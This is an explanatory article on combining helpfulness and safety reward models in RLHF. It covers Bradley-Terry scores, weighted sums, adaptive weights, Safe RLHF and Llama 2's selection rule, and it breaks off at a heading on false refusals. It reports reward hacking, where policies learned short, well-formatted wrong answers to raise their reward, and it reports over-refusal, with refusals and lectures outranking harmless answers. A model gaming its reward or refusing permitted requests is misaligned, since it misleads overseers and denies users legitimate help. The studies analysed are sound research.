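# Combining helpfulness and safety reward models through transformed scores

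## Two reward models and one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. By 2026, RLHF was one of several stages in training a chat model, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

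A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Some developers train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, which gives them two numbers, but the training algorithm needs one. How they can sensibly combine the two depends on what a reward score means, and a score carries less information than one might expect.

### From preferences to scores

The raw material is a pile of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other:

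P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse is the logit, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Score gap (logit) | Probability of preferring the first response | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.01 | 1 to 99 |
| −2.20 | 0.10 | 1 to 9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
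| 1.10 | 0.75 | 3 to 1 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 99 to 1 |
| 6.91 | 0.999 | 999 to 1 |

The logit scale stretches differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 takes a slightly larger increase in score than going from 0.50 to 0.90, even though it adds only nine percentage points rather than forty.

The reward model is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If the chosen response scores 2.2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.1; if it scores 2.2 lower, the loss is about 2.3. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The model's untransformed output is the raw score, which has no upper or lower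 bound.

### The arbitrary offset

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt the scores 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. Now add 5 to both. The scores are 6.2 and 5.2, the gap is still 1, and the prediction is still 73%. This works for any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

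Because the loss contains only reward differences, no amount of preference data can determine c(x). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that only reward differences can be interpreted as logits. A raw score of 6.2 is neither good nor bad by itself. A helpfulness model and a safety model also have separate offsets, which can vary from prompt to prompt, so a helpfulness score of 3 and a safety score of 2 don't show that the response is more helpful than safe.

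Preference data does constrain the spread of the scores, because doubling every score would double the gaps and raise the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. Labels that rate single responses as good or bad also fix the offset. A reward model trained on such labels estimates the logit of the probability that a response is good, so adding 5 to its scores would make them wrong.

In practice, the offsets of trained reward models contain some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and checked their human helpfulness ratings. They did this for six reward models, first with raw scores and then after subtracting from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction cannot change the order of responses within a prompt, yet it lowered the mean rating of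 the kept set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with the largest drop for a model trained on pairwise preferences. Raw scores can therefore help in filtering a dataset across prompts, though the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee this.

### What the policy does with a reward

A policy that simply maximizes reward ends up in a bad place. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that it collapses into a degenerate distribution, in which the model loses the variety of its outputs. It can also find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. For each prompt, training then aims to maximize

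average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses that the policy produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point of their own training method. Call the best policy q:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

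The best policy, q, multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty strength, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this formula for the reward gives r = β log(q / π₀) + β log Z(x). Substituting that into the objective gives −β · KL(π ‖ q) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when π equals q, so q maximizes the objective.

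If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their rewards are 2 and 1, then at β = 1 the first becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second. With no other options, that is a split of 73 to 27. At β = 0.5 the factor is e² ≈ 7.4 and the split is 88 to 12. A response with a tiny starting probability can stay rare despite a good score, because the reward-based factor multiplies that probability. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

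The arbitrary offset also cancels here, because adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both every response's weight and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β). Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt therefore lead to the same optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues state.

That protection doesn't extend to nonlinear transformations of the scores, which Wang and colleagues warn are always sensitive to the offset. In the earlier example, σ(1.2) and σ(0.2) differ by about 0.22, while σ(6.2) and σ(5.2) differ by less than 0.004. Adding 5 to both scores would therefore reduce a clear signal for the policy to almost none, even though the responses and the preference between them stay the same.

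The formula describes where training would end if it optimized the objective perfectly. For Llama 2, Meta set β to 0.01 or 0.005. At 0.01, a reward gap of one unit would multiply the relative odds of two responses by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. Meta ran 200 to 400 training iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so it is safer to read the formula as the direction in which training moves the model. Some later recipes have no such optimum because they drop the KL term. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), lists the reasoning models OLMo 3 and Magistral as examples.

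Many current systems also apply group normalization to rewards before using them to update the policy. This step, part of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), takes the rewards for several sampled responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean from each and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and adding the same constant to all three would not change the results.

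### Why Meta trained two reward models

Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, is a well-documented case of the split. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines helpfulness as how well a response fulfills the user's request, and safety as whether the response is unsafe under Meta's guidelines. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb can be helpful but unsafe. Annotators followed different guidelines for each property, and for safety they focused on adversarial prompts. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in all.

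The researchers then trained one reward model for each property, starting both from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would begin with its knowledge. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, and about a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each model scored the annotators' choice higher, where random guessing would get 50%.

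| Reward model | Meta helpfulness test | Meta safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each model beats the other on its own test, by 7 points on helpfulness but only 1.7 on safety. The overall figures look low because the tests include many near-ties. Where annotators had called one response "significantly better", the safety model scored 94.3% on the safety test and the helpfulness model 89.9%. On the helpfulness test, the safety model scored 64.6% and the helpfulness model 80.7%. So the safety model judged helpfulness poorly even in clear cases, while the helpfulness model judged safety fairly well.

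Meta's possible explanation is that being as helpful as possible conflicts with refusing unsafe prompts, which may confuse a reward model during training. A single model would have to learn both which response is better and whether the prompt is adversarial or harmless. Using two models makes each task easier.

Touvron and colleagues also give examples where the two reward models disagree, scored from 0 to 1. An explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

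This does not establish that two models are necessary, since the table contains no model trained equally on both goals. A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately but also trained single reward models on the mixture, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on one kind of data did worse than chance on the other, while a model trained on both learned both. Another Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reports that joint training did not reduce accuracy on harmlessness. It did slightly worsen calibration, the match between predicted and actual preference rates, by making the models slightly under-confident.

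More recent evidence favors Meta's side, at least for small models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. Of the test items that at least one single-goal model got right, the mixed model also got an average of 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. The mixed models kept nearly all of these correct answers on easy instruction-following tests and lost the most on adversarial tests, where a response looks helpful but isn't. All 54 were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and the survey notes that Anthropic's mixed models handled different data mixtures better as they grew. The two sets of results would be consistent if interference between the goals fades with model size, but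 neither study tests that directly.

Apart from any effect on accuracy, keeping the scores separate lets developers specify the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety explicitly and change it without retraining either reward model. A jointly trained reward model also makes this tradeoff, but the proportions of its training data determine it implicitly.

Developers have kept using separate helpfulness and safety reward models since Llama 2. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model built on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model built on one with 8 billion. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Because of this difference in training data, the safety score has a fixed zero point and the helpfulness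 score does not.

Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response. Llama 2's developers asked several versions of their model, trained with different amounts of safety data, for jokes to use at a comedy roast. One version supplied an insult about the target's wrinkles, which scored 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. Another refused, scoring 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.93 for safety. Neither response scores higher on both, so ranking them requires a combination rule, a formula that turns the two scores into one reward. The choice of rule determines which failures a response can make up for with its other score. If the rule adds the scores, the refusal's safety can make up for its unhelpfulness, and on another prompt a dangerous answer can make up for the danger by being very helpful. Llama 2's rule uses only one of the two scores for each response.

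## Why a weighted sum lets one score pay for the other

The most common combination rule multiplies each raw score by a fixed weight and adds the results. For a helpfulness score r_h and a safety score r_s, the reward is

R(x, y) = w_h · r_h(x, y) + w_s · r_s(x, y)

where both weights are positive. Developers often make the weights add up to 1, so that a single number describes the balance. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), which proposes an alternative, calls this rule the dominant practical workaround for a basic difficulty: in general, no single policy maximizes several rewards at once. In the wider study of decision problems with several objectives, too, weighted sums are "by far the most popular" way of reducing them to one, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

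### A constant exchange rate

If one response has a lower safety score than another, it needs a helpfulness score that is higher by w_s / w_h times the safety difference to earn the same reward. With weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, 1.5 points of helpfulness make up for each missing point of safety. This is true whether a very safe response becomes slightly less safe, falling from 6 to 5, or an already dangerous response becomes more dangerous, falling from −3 to −4.

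Because differences between raw scores are logits, adding one point multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by e, or about 2.7. At equal weights, a tenfold rise in the odds on helpfulness therefore offsets a tenfold fall in the odds on safety. If a response beats some alternative on helpfulness 99% of the time, raising that to 99.9% adds 2.3 points, enough to offset a fall in its safety win rate from 50% to 9%. People would hardly notice this gain in helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect a difference that small between two very good responses.

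The paper's example compares two responses on two properties, A and B. For each property, a reference response to the same prompt marks the "good enough" level, and each new response is judged by how often people would prefer it to that reference.

| Response | Beats the reference on A | Beats the reference on B | Sum of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 (logit 2.20) | 0.90 (logit 2.20) | 4.39 |
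| Second | 0.45 (logit −0.20) | 0.99 (logit 4.60) | 4.39 |

The two responses tie exactly, because adding logits multiplies odds and both products are 81. The first response has odds of 9 to 1 on both properties, while the second has odds of 9 to 11 on A and 99 to 1 on B. The raw scores differ from these logits only by the scores of the reference responses, which are the same for both rows and so cancel.

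If a developer trains on the sum of the raw scores, the optimal policy produces the two responses in the same ratio as the starting model. If the starting model produces the second response three times as often as the first, the trained model will too, even though the second response loses to the reference more often than it wins on A, which might be safety. The log-sigmoid scores that Wang and colleagues propose, described in a later section, would multiply the probability of the first response relative to the second by about 1.8.

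A different weighting settles this pair. If A is safety and gets a weight of 0.8, the first response scores 2.20 and the second 0.76. But a third response with the same poor safety and a helpfulness logit of 11.8, or odds of about 130,000 to 1, would tie with the first again. In general, a safety loss of L and a helpfulness gain of G change the reward by

w_h · G − w_s · L

which is positive whenever G is larger than (w_s / w_h) · L. Raw scores have no upper bound, so for every choice of positive weights, some large enough gain in helpfulness outweighs any given loss of safety.

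Reward models produce scores within a limited range, so with a heavy safety weight, the helpfulness gain needed to offset a safety loss can fall outside that range. But the same weight also magnifies small safety differences. If safety has nine times the weight of helpfulness, a safety gap of 0.2 (a 55% preference) cancels a helpfulness gap of 1.8 (an 86% preference). The policy would give up clear improvements in helpfulness for safety differences that may be only noise in the reward model.

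### Averages and single responses

Some critics also claim that a weighted sum cannot find balanced solutions at all. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train language models to modify drug molecules so that several properties improve together. Their argument concerns the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one objective means giving up some of another. They say the front between competing drug properties is typically "strictly concave", and that a linear objective on such a front always ends up at the extremes, with one property excellent and another sacrificed.

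This is true only if "concave" means that the front bends inward, toward low scores on both objectives. On a front that bulges outward, equal weights give a point in the middle. Whether a front bends inward depends on whether its points are single responses or whole policies.

Here are three invented responses to a borderline request, with scores relative to a reference response:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward at equal weights of 0.5 |
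|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Refusal | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Careful partial answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three responses are on the Pareto front, since none is worse than another on both scores. But no weights make the partial answer win. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, full compliance earns 6w − 1 and refusal earns 5 − 6w. These two rewards always average 2, so at least one of them is higher than the partial answer's 1.5. Gao and colleagues are therefore right that a weighted sum can miss a balanced option when choosing a single response.

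A policy, however, is a probability distribution over responses. One that complies half the time and refuses half the time averages 2 on helpfulness and 2 on safety, which beats the partial answer on both. Any two policies can be mixed this way. A policy that follows the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t has average scores on the straight line between theirs. The set of attainable average scores therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Through every point on the front of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights at which the point is optimal.

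*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for reinforcement learning and notes that the result holds only if policies may randomize. *Panacea* (2024) makes the argument for language models, where a mixture of two distributions over outputs is also a distribution over outputs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise claims full coverage only for convex fronts. So the common complaint is wrong for average rewards over randomized policies, though two practical problems remain. A particular network may be unable to represent some mixtures. And where the front is straight, one set of weights gives every point on that stretch the same score, so the weights alone don't determine where on it training ends.

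Gao and colleagues also report an experiment in which their model, before reinforcement learning, improved the targeted properties while keeping the others stable for 33.7% of molecules. Training on the arithmetic mean of the property scores lowered this to 24.2%, and the similarity between the new molecules and the originals fell from 0.58 to 0.35. The linear rule failed here, but the experiment doesn't establish that the shape of the front was the cause, because the properties had very different numerical scales and the comparison didn't include an arithmetic mean of rescaled scores.

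The convexity argument also points to a stronger complaint about weighted sums. As *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes out in its definition of the objective, the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages:

average of R = w_h · (average of r_h) + w_s · (average of r_s)

Apart from the KL penalty, the training objective depends only on the policy's average helpfulness and average safety scores. A policy that scores 2 on both properties in every answer ties with one that alternates between full compliance and refusal. But each user gets a single answer, and half of the second policy's answers are less safe than the reference.

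The KL penalty doesn't make the policy favor the partial answer. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often, then at equal weights of 0.5 and β = 1 the optimal policy complies 38% of the time, refuses 38% and gives the partial answer 23%. At β = 0.1 the partial answer falls to 0.3%. The convexity result guarantees a good average, but here the policy reaches it by mixing compliance and refusal, which are both bad answers.

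### When easy rewards pay for a hard one

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a training run in which gains on two rewards outweighed a loss on a third. They trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards for a correct final answer, the required format and a limited length. Each reward ranged from 0 to 1, and all three had the same fixed weight. Between training steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the policy had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers. By subtraction, the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

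The total still ranked a good answer highest, since a correct, well-formatted and short answer earns 3 and the shortcut earns 2. The trouble came from the answers the policy produced, because a correct answer that breaks both of the other rules earns only 1. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two of these and six shortcuts. The mean reward is 1.75, and group normalization gives the correct answers −1.73 and the shortcuts +0.58, so the update makes correct answers less likely. Once all eight responses are shortcuts, their rewards are identical, so every normalized reward is zero and the group provides no signal in favor of correctness. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a trap that can form even when each reward is valid.

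Training with equal weights lowered the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. The researchers also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised the result to 45.9%. At those weights, a correct answer that fails the other two criteria ties with the shortcut of meeting only those two. They did not report a run with a larger fixed weight on accuracy. Because these rewards cannot exceed 1, a weight on accuracy greater than the other two combined would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. No weight can guarantee such a ranking for unbounded helpfulness and safety scores.

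Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of answer quality, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Around step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had dropped to about 19.9%. Verma first suspected that responses were getting cut off and doubled the maximum length, but the collapse happened again.

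Yuan and colleagues used mathematics in this experiment and leave safety to future work. They also trained models on learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Equal weights worked well there, raising the Qwen model's overall score from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100, and adapting the weights added only 0.6. Those three scores tend to rise and fall together, so there is little room for a high score on one to offset a low score on another. Helpfulness and safety often conflict on dangerous requests, so the mathematics result is probably the closer analogy for those prompts, though a safety reward model could behave differently from a format check.

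### Why developers still use weighted sums

One advantage of a weighted sum is that the arbitrary offsets of the two reward models don't affect the optimal policy. They add up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Developers therefore don't need reference responses and don't have to decide what counts as good enough. They do have to deal with differences of scale, which a later section covers.

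A weighted sum is also simple to tune. Wang and colleagues used one as a baseline in their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and tried nine helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A weight of 0.6 worked best for reinforcement learning and 0.5 for best-of-k sampling, which generates k responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, uses fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, then adds a third reward, "Love", that predicts whether a user will react with a heart. Raising the Love weight from 0 to 0.3 increased heart reactions by 28% in a live test, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. A weight of 0.1 increased heart reactions by 9.7% with a smaller drop in helpfulness. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so a single response could not offset a low safety score with a high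 Love score, but gains in ordinary conversations could still offset losses in adversarial ones.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for models that write out their reasoning. The method adds four rewards with fixed weights. They cover whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful. On a harmful prompt, the grader follows a list prepared for that prompt and gives the usefulness reward for safe and constructive advice. Detailed help with the harmful task is not supposed to earn that reward. This definition of usefulness removes part of the conflict before the rewards are added. Safety can also conflict with general reasoning ability, and the method doesn't rely on weights alone to handle this. When the two training updates point in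 opposing directions, it removes the part of the safety update that would reduce reasoning performance.

### Weights that change during training

Another defense is that the weights need not stay fixed. Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates them as training goes on. For each reward i, it multiplies three factors:

- shortfall: softplus(k_s · (mean of all rewards − mean of reward i))
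- volatility: 1 + λ · (standard deviation of reward i / mean of reward i)
- progress: softplus(−k_p · recent change in reward i)

Here softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth function that is always positive. The constants k_s, k_p and λ set the strength of each factor. AMRP then rescales the products so that the weights average 1. A reward gets more weight if it lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving.

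Suppose accuracy averages 0.10 and format and length both average 0.95. With the default k_s = 5, and ignoring the other two factors, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.61 and the others about 0.20 each. A correct answer that breaks both other rules now scores 2.61 and the shortcut scores 0.39, which reverses the ranking that caused the collapse.

With AMRP, the Qwen model's average accuracy reached 60.7%, compared with 37.5% under equal weights. Its format and length scores were about 70%, well below the 94% under equal weights. The equally weighted model has a higher simple average across the three criteria, 75.4 to 66.8. AMRP's result is still better because accuracy matters more than format or length in mathematics, and equal weights don't account for that.

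AMRP would be difficult to apply to raw helpfulness and safety scores because it compares the average levels of different rewards and assumes that they share a scale, while the level of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score would make safety look like the lagging objective and raise its weight. AMRP is also an ordinary weighted sum between updates, and it adjusts the weights based on averages over many responses. A high helpfulness score can therefore still offset the low safety score of a single unsafe response in an otherwise safe batch.

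### Safe RLHF and the average response

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the weight to an explicit safety limit. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe, so positive costs indicate unsafe responses and negative costs indicate safe ones.

The researchers begin with the requirement one would want, that every response to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. Guaranteeing this with reinforcement learning is hard, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

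maximize the average of r_h, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

where C is the cost and d makes the limit stricter when it is positive. They solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that sets the price of breaking the limit. The policy maximizes

average of r_h − λ · (average of C + d)

and λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In their update rule, log λ changes by α · λ · (average of C + d), where α is a learning rate. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8%.

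For any fixed λ, the expression equals the average of r_h − λC, minus the constant λd. If −C is the safety score, r_h − λC is a weighted sum with weight 1 on helpfulness and λ on safety. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) derives the corresponding optimal policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential factor for reward and another for λ times safety. The Lagrange multiplier method finds a suitable weight on safety automatically, but with that weight, a response's helpfulness can still offset its harm.

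A limit on the average cost can be met even when some responses are seriously unsafe. Nine responses with a cost of −3 each and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues used that limit in their first round of training and tightened it to −3 in the next two. These ten responses would fail the stricter limit, but they would pass if the nine safe ones had a cost of −6 each, because the average would then be −3.4.

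Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, which also included new adversarial prompts and newly trained reward and cost models, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed safety weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

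That comparison supports adapting the weight during training. It doesn't show that a weighted sum couldn't have reached the final tradeoff, since the theory implies that a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would have the same optimum. The seven values may not have included that weight, or a changing weight may help a training run that stops well before the optimum.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee. Its algorithm trains the model to keep its average cost within a limit, and estimates that cost pessimistically by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the measured average. It then tests the model on held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead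 of a model. A developer can set the accepted probability of returning a model that breaks the limit.

The guarantee still concerns the average, so it doesn't limit how harmful the worst responses may be. The pessimistic margin covers uncertainty about that average, so it shrinks with more test responses. With 1,000 responses and a 5% error rate, the basic margin is about 0.05 standard deviations, before an adjustment that makes it larger.

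The zero point of the cost scores is also a problem. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels, and comparisons don't determine the offset of each prompt's scores. When Dai and colleagues tried a cost model of this kind, the sign of its scores matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, and they found no usable threshold between safe and unsafe responses. A high-confidence bound on such a score can be statistically correct and still give little information about how many responses are safe.

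## How Llama 2 chooses between the two scores

Llama 2 uses a selection rule, which passes on one of the two scores for each response and ignores the other. For a prompt p and a response g, Touvron and colleagues define the combined score R_c as

R_c(g | p) = R_s(g | p), if p has a safety tag or R_s(g | p) < 0.15

R_c(g | p) = R_h(g | p), otherwise

Here R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both as sigmoid values between 0 and 1. The full reward is

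R(g | p) = whiten(logit(R_c(g | p))) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The logit undoes the sigmoid, whitening rescales the result across the batch, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. The logit and whitening, which the next section explains, don't change the order of responses within a batch. So the choice between R_s and R_h determines which of two responses scores higher before the KL penalty.

### Reading the rule line by line

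Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe responses. A response receives its safety score if its prompt is tagged or if that score is below 0.15. Otherwise, it receives its helpfulness score.

The explanation of Ponzi schemes mentioned earlier gets its safety score of 0.21, a poor result, if the prompt is tagged. Otherwise it gets its helpfulness score of 0.98, because its safety score is just above the threshold.

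The comedy roast request shows how the rule ranks several answers to one prompt, listed here in order of increasing safety data.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Earns with a tag | Earns without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult about someone's mother | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Insult about wrinkles | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Objection, then two mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
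| Refusal (half of the safety data) | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Refusal (all of the safety data) | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

With a tag, both refusals score higher than the mild jokes, by 0.02 and 0.03, although the refusals are less helpful. Without a tag, the insult about wrinkles scores highest by a wide margin. The mild jokes never rank first, though they are arguably the best answer because they give the user something usable and hurt nobody.

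### What the threshold catches

Touvron and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 to filter out unsafe responses and report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means that 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, and that 55% of all the unsafe responses scored below 0.15.

In Meta's preference data, the safety labels mark only one response as unsafe in 18% of the pairs, both in 35% and neither in 47%, so about 44% of the responses are unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, 1,000 responses contain 440 unsafe ones. The threshold catches 242 of these and misses 198, and it wrongly flags about 30 of the 560 safe ones (5%).

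Unsafe responses that the threshold misses matter mainly on untagged prompts, because the rule uses the safety score for every response to a tagged prompt. If the recall carried over to untagged prompts, the rule would use only the helpfulness score for about 45% of the unsafe responses to them.

A threshold of 0.5 would catch more unsafe responses, since the paper reports that 90.4% of them score below it. If both figures describe the same version of the safety model, about 35% of unsafe responses score between 0.15 and 0.5. The safety model rates these as more likely unsafe than safe, but when the prompt is untagged, the rule uses the helpfulness score instead. Meta doesn't report the precision at 0.5, so it's unclear how many safe responses the higher threshold would flag.

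The case for a low threshold is that unsafe responses to ordinary prompts are rare. Suppose that 1% of the responses to untagged prompts are unsafe and that the threshold works as well on them as on the test set. Out of 10,000 responses, it would flag 55 of the 100 unsafe ones and roughly 530 safe ones, so nine out of ten flagged responses would be safe. The real number of false alarms is probably much lower, since an answer about gardening looks less dangerous than a careful answer to an adversarial prompt. But precision depends on how common unsafe responses are, and the reported 0.89 comes from a test set that contains many of them.

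A fixed threshold also needs a score with a meaningful zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. Meta added a second term to the safety model's training loss to teach it to separate safe from unsafe responses, which raised the recall at 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta also compared both reward models' scores with human quality ratings on a seven-point scale and found that they matched well overall. Both results support using the safety score as an absolute measure, at least on prompts like those in Meta's tests.

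### What the rule lets a response trade away

The selection rule stops a high helpfulness score from making up for a low safety score in two cases. If the prompt is tagged, the reward depends only on the safety score. The same is true if the prompt is untagged but the response's safety score is below 0.15, so that response's reward is also below 0.15.

But when Llama 2 ignores a score, a response isn't penalized for doing worse on it. Suppose an untagged prompt has two responses, one with a safety score of 0.99 and a helpfulness score of 0.80, and the other with 0.16 and 0.81. The second wins because only helpfulness counts here. A weighted sum would favor it only if safety had almost no weight. On tagged prompts only safety counts, so a tiny gain in safety can outweigh any loss of helpfulness.

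The reward also jumps at the threshold. Suppose a slightly less safe version of the Ponzi explanation scores 0.14 for safety instead of 0.21 and is just as helpful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would judge the original safer only 62% of the time. Yet on an untagged prompt, the combined score falls from 0.98 to 0.14, a drop of 5.7 on the logit scale. A small error in the safety score near 0.15 can therefore change the reward greatly, and training strongly rewards responses that score just above the threshold.

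The jump can also lower the combined score when the safety score rises. If a response has a helpfulness score of 0.04, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its combined score from 0.14 to 0.04. The rule limits the combined score of an unsafe response, but it does not guarantee that every acceptable response scores higher.

On tagged prompts, helpfulness is rewarded only to the extent that the safety score reflects it, which isn't much. When annotators compared two safe responses from the safety test set, the safety model's scores matched their choice 56.9% of the time, not far above chance, though many of these pairs were probably close. Once a policy has learned to answer tagged prompts safely, the reward barely distinguishes a useful safe answer from a bare refusal.

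This makes the tags important. Meta's annotators wrote adversarial prompts for the safety data, and Meta reused those prompts in reinforcement learning, so a tag may have recorded only where a prompt came from. An annotator trying to provoke an unsafe answer can still write a harmless prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination" and then invites her out for a slice. The version trained on all the safety data declined and lectured the user about respectful language. That response scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. Five versions trained on less safety data played along, with helpfulness scores from 0.81 to 0.92 and safety scores from 0.44 to 0.74. The refusal would rank last by a wide margin if the prompt were untagged, but above four of the five good answers if it were tagged.

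### False refusals in Llama 2

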